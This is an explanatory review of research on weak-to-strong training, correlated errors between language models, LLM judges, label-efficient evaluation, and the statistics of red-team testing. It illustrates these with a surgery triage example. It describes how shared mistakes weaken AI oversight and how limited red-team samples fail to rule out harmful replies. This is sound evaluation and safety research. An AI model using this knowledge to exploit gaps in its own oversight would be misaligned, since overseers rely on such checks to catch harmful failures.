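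Experiments tested the idea with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion on 19 language datasets. The student generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose, but it could do worse than its teacher when there were too few such examples or when detection was too noisy.

In their simulation, the student gained most on hard-only examples, where its teacher was guessing. On easy-only examples, it did worse than its teacher when there was little overlap and approached the teacher's accuracy as the overlap grew. So a student can lose accuracy on a slice its teacher labels well while gaining on one its teacher labels poorly.

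### Agreement that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore introduces a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement assumes that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has k options, then:

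chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Two models that are each 50% accurate reach the same similarity by agreeing on 75%.

The more similar the teacher and the untrained student were, the less the student gained from weak-to-strong training, with a correlation of −0.85. But much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that difference reduced the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

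The forecast is also for a whole dataset. A developer can measure observed agreement without trusted labels, but chance agreement depends on each model's accuracy. To use the measure on a slice, the developer would need to know both models' accuracy there, which the measure was supposed to help predict.

### Mistakes that grow more alike

If useful disagreement comes from models making different mistakes, it may become rarer in future. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy.

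Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers, but accurate models had more similar errors even after the researchers allowed for this.

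Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the same right answer, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Little structure remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotated order of the options. This suggests that shared failures may not reveal a coherent slice, although models could still share wrong answers on individual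 questions.

Shared mistakes limit how much a developer gains by adding models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote may account for some of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote does not show which one.

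Models used as judges have the same weakness. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

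*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern to AI agents that do safety research. Agents with the same weights and training may make related mistakes, so several studies that agree may provide less evidence than they seem to. In a mild form of this problem, the nine copies of Claude soon concentrated on a few similar ideas when Wen and colleagues did not give them different starting directions.

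### Weak models as a guide to stronger ones

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mistakes to help the stronger model. It collects the mistakes of small models and shows some of them, with explanations, to a larger model before the larger model answers a new question.

They had three small models from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family answer about 15,000 maths questions, five times each. They checked the answers against known solutions and kept the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini then described what had gone wrong in each, such as a skipped step or an incorrect formula. This gave each family a failure profile, which shows how common each type of mistake is among its errors. The table compares the combined profile of the small models with that of a large one:

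| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Types in both top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 |

A developer could therefore use a small model's mistakes to decide what to test in a larger one from the same family. But the profiles describe only the types of mistake, so two models could have identical profiles without ever failing on the same question. The profiles also leave out how often each model is wrong.

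The practical benefit was small. On a standard set of maths problems, the larger Qwen model scored 84.0% with CritICL, compared with 83.2% for the best alternative, which takes a majority vote over five answers. CritICL needs only one answer per question, so it uses less compute. On three smaller sets of competition problems, the differences were not statistically significant, and on one of them CritICL scored slightly lower.

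CritICL also depends on trusted labels from the start, since Wu and colleagues needed the known solutions to decide which answers were wrong. With the receptionist's labels instead, the collection would miss any calmly worded emergency that both the receptionist and the small model labeled "routine".

The results may also apply to the agents' experiment, because its teacher and student were both Qwen models. If the two tend to make the same types of mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. However, Wu and colleagues compared Qwen models from a single generation, and the agents' teacher and student came from different generations.

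### Dangerous answers that many models share

A clinical study shows how shared mistakes can concentrate in a few dangerous cases. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked every option that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on it. The researchers call choosing such an option a high-risk error.

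The models averaged 73.5% accuracy when given only the question, and made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions. On 15 questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. Those questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On the worst one, all 34 models were wrong and 33 made a high-risk error.

Confidence was a poor warning sign. Wind and colleagues measured it by asking a model the same question repeatedly and scoring the consistency of its answers from 0 to 100. The average was 94.9 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. About two thirds of the high-risk errors scored at least 80.

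Voting didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tested four groups of three models, and on average all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models were each wrong 30% of the time, independently, and were equally likely to pick any of three wrong options, this would happen on 0.3% of questions. Unanimity is still some evidence that an answer is right, since the majority vote was wrong on 17% of questions, but about a third of those wrong votes were unanimous.

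The researchers also gave the models extra information:

| Information given | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk errors made with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Text from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Moving from one search to several raised average accuracy, but it also raised the rate of high-risk errors by 0.7 points. That is only between one and two questions per model, so it is weak evidence of real harm. Confident errors rose more. The radiologist's explanations helped far more than any search, but the radiologist wrote them knowing the correct answers, so a hospital could not expect the same improvement.

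These results come from one small test, and the safety labels are uncertain. A second, less experienced radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. The models did not learn from one another's labels, so the study shows that models can share dangerous mistakes, but not that weak-to-strong training causes them.

### What agreement can rule out

Agreement is more useful for detecting a degraded slice than for finding out whether a model is right. A student can do worse than its teacher only on inputs where the teacher is right and the student is wrong, and on all of those the two disagree. If D is the share of a slice on which they disagree, then:

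student's accuracy ≥ teacher's accuracy − D

If the student agrees with the receptionist on 98% of a slice, its accuracy there can be at most 2 points lower than the receptionist's. A developer can measure this agreement without any trusted labels. The same limit applies when comparing the student before and after training. If training changed 30% of its answers on a slice, its accuracy there could have fallen by up to 30 points, so slices with many changed answers are a sensible place to start checking.

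Disagreement also shows that someone is wrong, because two different answers can't both be correct:

teacher's error rate + student's error rate ≥ D

If two models disagree on 30% of the messages from Friday afternoons, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more of those messages. The disagreement rate doesn't show which one.

Neither formula limits the mistakes they share, such as calmly worded emergencies that both the student and the receptionist mark "routine".

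## What unlabelled data cannot decide, and how many trusted labels are needed

Agreement between a student and its teacher limits how far apart their accuracies can be, but it doesn't show which is more accurate. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai prove that for a simple kind of student, even unlimited unlabelled data can be insufficient to decide this. They also work out what information is missing and how many trusted labels are needed to supply it.

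### Errors the student inherits

Li and Cai's student is linear. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. This is like training only the last layer of a pretrained network. Li and Cai measure error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth.

Such a student can copy only patterns that its features can express. It therefore inherits the part of the teacher's error that fits its features and filters out the rest. If the student fits its labels as closely as it can, then:

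teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

- I is the part of the teacher's error that the student inherits.
- F is the part that it filters out.
- A is the error the student would have even with trusted labels, because its features can't express the whole truth.

The student beats its teacher only if F is larger than A. Suppose A is 2 and the teacher's error is 5, split into parts of 4 and 1. If the student filters out the larger part and inherits the smaller, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it filters out the smaller part and inherits the larger, its error is 4 + 2 = 6. The teacher is equally accurate in both cases, but the PGR is 0.67 in the first and −0.33 in the second.

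The receptionist at the doctor's surgery may make more mistakes when the waiting room is full. The student model can't learn this pattern because its input doesn't include how full the room is. But its input does include the patient's wording, so it can learn to mark calmly worded emergencies "routine", as the receptionist does.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, also study linear students but follow the training step by step. They divide the student's error into three parts: a mismatch between the student's and teacher's features, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. The student first learns the directions in which the data vary most and may barely learn those in which they vary little. A strong student can therefore filter out noise from its weak teacher's training and come close to what the teacher would have learned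 under ideal conditions.

Ideal conditions would not help a teacher whose features can't distinguish calmly worded emergencies from routine messages. The student may also learn the features of a rare slice late or not at all, because a feature present in only a few inputs usually varies little across the whole dataset. That would keep the student from learning wrong labels on the slice, but also from learning the correct ones.

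### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai's main example has three features, u, z and v. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The teacher always predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
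| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain over its teacher | −1 | 3 |
| Error with trusted labels | 1 | 1 |
| PGR | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference between prediction and truth. In the first world, the teacher's prediction differs from the truth by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The teacher's v term is correct there, and the student's error is larger by 1 because it can't use v. In the second world, the teacher's v term has the wrong sign, which adds 4 to its error. Leaving v out adds only 1 to the student's error.

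The inputs and both models' predictions are the same in the two worlds. Any method that uses only these cannot tell the worlds apart, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student beats its teacher.

A second teacher in the example predicts −2u + z − v. Its error is 11.25 in the first world and 3.25 in the second, the reverse of the first teacher's errors. So unlabelled data can't show which teacher is better either. The best mixture of labels takes five eighths from the first teacher in one world and three eighths in the other.

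One exact trusted label would be enough to tell these two worlds apart, because the two truths have opposite signs on every input. Real problems have many possible truths, but the missing information is still a single number for each teacher:

gain = average(teacher²) − average(student²) − 2 × average[truth × (teacher − student)]

A developer can calculate the first two averages, which are 6 and 5 in the example, from the predictions. The last average requires trusted labels and is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. The number of labels needed to tell whether the gain is positive rises with the inverse square of the gain's size, so a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels.

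Knowing exactly how the teacher learned from the truth can sometimes replace trusted labels. This might be possible if the teacher is a regression on known features, but no one has an exact model of how the receptionist makes judgments.

The proofs cover squared error and linear students, and don't directly apply to a language model whose internal features change during training. All the experiments use artificial data, and Li and Cai leave open how often a teacher's accuracy and its value to a student differ in practice. But the basic obstacle, that different true answers can be compatible with the same inputs and predictions, doesn't depend on the kind of model.

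### The change in accuracy on one slice

For yes-or-no labels, the missing information takes a simpler form. Let D again be the share of a slice on which the teacher and student disagree, and let r be how often the student is right when they do. Exactly one of them is right on each disagreement, so:

student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy = rD − (1 − r)D = D(2r − 1)

Only r depends on the true answers. If the true answer to every disputed question were reversed, all the student's wins would become losses, but the unlabelled data would be the same. Without trusted labels, the change in accuracy could therefore be anywhere between −D and D.

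The developer needs trusted labels only for the disagreements. Suppose the receptionist and the student disagree on 10% of a slice. A doctor labels 50 of these disagreements, chosen at random, and finds that the student is right on 20, or 40%. The estimated change is 0.10 × (0.80 − 1), a loss of 2 percentage points. With n labelled disagreements, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × 2D × √(r(1 − r)/n)

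The margin here is 2.7 points, so the true change could be between a loss of 4.7 points and a gain of 0.7. If the student's win rate stayed at 40%, the doctor would need about 93 labels to reduce the margin to 2 points.

Labelling only disagreements saves a lot of work. A random sample of messages from this slice would have to include about 500 to contain 50 disagreements. The table shows how many labels are enough for a margin of 2 points, whatever the value of r:

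| Disagreement on the slice | Disagreements to label | Messages in the slice needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 480 |
| 10% | 96 | 960 |
| 20% | 384 | 1,920 |
| 30% | 864 | 2,880 |

The doctor doesn't have to read the messages counted in the last column, but someone has to decide which messages belong to the slice. The same calculation works for the student before and after training, with D as the share of answers that changed. With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong when they disagree, so the doctor has to count each model's correct answers separately.

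Testing many slices requires more labels per slice. Even if accuracy had not changed on any of 20 slices, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one showed a change larger than its margin of error. Keeping that chance below 5% takes about 2.4 times as many labels per slice.

The doctor's mistakes can also hide part of a loss. If the doctor mislabels 10% of the disagreements, at the same rate whichever model was right, a true loss of 2 points will look like 1.6 on average. Disagreements are often the hardest cases, so the doctor may make more mistakes on them than on ordinary messages.

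### Mistakes that both models make

The formula for the change in accuracy leaves out every mistake that the teacher and student share. Suppose a slice contains 100 calmly worded emergencies, and both the receptionist and the student mark 90 of them "routine". They disagree on the other 10, where the student is right on four and the receptionist on six. The formula correctly gives a loss of 2 points, but it doesn't show that both miss more than 90% of the emergencies.

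To find the student's accuracy as well as the change, the doctor also has to label some cases where the two agree. If a is how often they are right when they agree, then:

student's accuracy = Dr + (1 − D)a

Suppose D is 10% and the doctor labels 50 agreements, of which 80% are right. The margin of error on the student's accuracy is then about 10 points, compared with 2.7 points for the change. The agreements make up 90% of the slice, so uncertainty about them has a much larger effect. A developer therefore often needs far fewer labels to find out whether a slice is degraded than to find out how well the student does there.

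### Estimating subgroup accuracy from several models

A developer with several models for the same task can get more from a few trusted labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, present a method called SSME, which works in two steps:

1. Fit a statistical model of how the classifiers' scores are distributed for each true class, using both labelled and unlabelled examples. This uses expectation-maximization, the same technique as the EM posterior.
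2. Use it to estimate the chance of each possible label for every unlabelled example. Draw labels at random according to these chances, score the classifiers against them, and average the results over many draws.

On five yes-or-no tasks with 20 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, SSME's estimates of accuracy had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for the closest alternative. SSME's advantage over using labelled data alone shrinks as labels become more plentiful. Estimating accuracy from labelled data alone gave an error 5.6 times as large as SSME's with 20 labels, but only 1.6 times as large with 100.

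In a test on subgroups, the classifiers predicted critical outcomes for patients in MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records from the Boston area. The table gives the average error in the estimates as a fraction of the error from using labelled examples alone, again with 20 labels. The average covers accuracy and three other performance measures.

| Method | Age groups | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
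| Labelled examples alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian calibration | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SSME | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

SSME therefore reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. For age and race, it was only slightly better than Bayesian calibration, an older method that adjusts one classifier's probabilities at a time. Labelled examples alone are also a weak baseline, since 20 labels leave only about ten for each sex.

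SSME assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. For subgroups, it must also assume that the same scores imply the same label probabilities in every group, because Shanmugam and colleagues estimate the labels from the scores alone and then select the members of the group. This second assumption did not hold for the hospital algorithm trained on medical costs, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

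SSME would also fail on a slice where all the models make the same mistake. Suppose every model gives calmly worded emergencies a 5% chance of being urgent and marks them "routine", and that 3% of all messages with such scores are urgent. SSME would then estimate that about 3% of the messages in this slice are urgent and that the models are about 97% accurate, although they get every one wrong. The trusted labels might not reveal the problem either. If the slice contains 5% of all messages, 20 random labels have a 36% chance of including none from it.

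### What a weaker judge can save

Developers also use language models as judges to mark other models' answers, which is much cheaper than paying experts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many trusted labels this can save. Their starting point is a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small trusted sample to correct the judge's average:

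estimated accuracy = judge's average on the large set + (true average − judge's average on the small set)

Suppose a judge marks 85% of 10,000 answers as right. On another 200 answers with trusted labels, it marks 84% as right, but only 80% are. The corrected estimate is 85 + (80 − 84), or 81%.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average but adds uncertainty, because it comes from a small sample. With the best weighting of the judge's marks, and however many answers the judge marks, n trusted labels are worth at most:

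n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better without more information about the individual questions. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, for example from 200 to 100.

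A judge can agree with the truth often and still not be useful. If a model is 90% accurate, a judge that marks every answer as right will agree with the truth 90% of the time but provide no information. A judge that correctly marks 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones has the same agreement rate but is more useful. Its squared correlation with the truth, ρ², is about 0.39, so 100 trusted labels combined with its labels would be worth about 164 trusted labels alone.

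In the surgery example, the student is right on 82.3% of messages and the receptionist on 70%. If the developer used the receptionist's labels to judge the student, those labels could replace at most about 24% of the doctor's.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. With right-or-wrong marks, the number of trusted labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Larger reductions are possible when judging is easier than doing the task, as it may be when a judge can check a program by running it. Dividing the questions into groups before sampling can also produce reductions beyond the limit, but it rarely did so in their tests of leading models.

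A weak judge used without correction can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. Any other correct answers they give are on questions the judge got wrong, so those answers lower their scores, and the best model gets the lowest score. A developer who scores slices against weak labels can misorder them for the same reason.

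*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds a similar limit on what comparisons between pairs of answers can show. If a judge prefers longer answers, those answers may be better or the judge may favour length, and its choices alone cannot show how much each contributes. A few trusted labels can test for such a bias. The researchers found a strong preference for length in cheap judges and none in the most advanced ones, so they recommend testing each judge separately.

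### Sample sizes for rare failures

When a failure is both rare and dangerous, even a perfect judge may need a very large sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how large for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful replies. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance that n independent trials produce none is:

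(1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many trials are needed to keep this chance below 5%. The last column shows how often a model would give no harmful replies on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

| True rate of harmful replies | Trials needed | Chance of none in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

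If n trials produce no harmful replies, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. With 520 trials, the rate is probably below 0.57%. That may be reassuring for a mild harm, but much less so for one that could kill someone.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. So a test can be large enough to rule out a 1% harm rate but far too small to show that an update doubled the rate from 0.5%.

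The sample size should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a certain harm rate or half that rate. If approving a model with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If each template produces m prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of c, the number of prompts is worth only about:

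n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out even a 1% failure rate.

When testing a slice, every trial has to come from that slice. To rule out a 1% miss rate on calmly worded emergencies, the doctor needs 299 of them. If they make up 5% of messages, a random sample would need about 5,980 messages. For a slice as rare as ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, it would need nearly 600,000 messages. A search by keyword or by a language model could find candidates much faster, but the test would leave out any case the search missed.

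Writing test prompts by hand avoids the search, but the prompts may differ from what real users write. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with about 9,000 real chatbot queries, and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference is partly intended, since the test sets imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. But without evidence that the test resembles real use, finding no failures in the test doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

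A test designed to find one particular flaw can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of testers gets a harmful reply from 90% of models with the flaw and from 10% of acceptable models. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model has the flaw fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a harmful reply to provide as much evidence if the harm rate were 0.1% in a flawed model and 0.05% in an acceptable one. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial because each attempt builds on the last.

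Testers can measure such rates only by trying their method on models whose condition they already know. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests detect it. The surgery could train one student on labels that mark every calmly worded emergency "routine" and another on the doctor's corrections, then check how often its test correctly identifies which is which.
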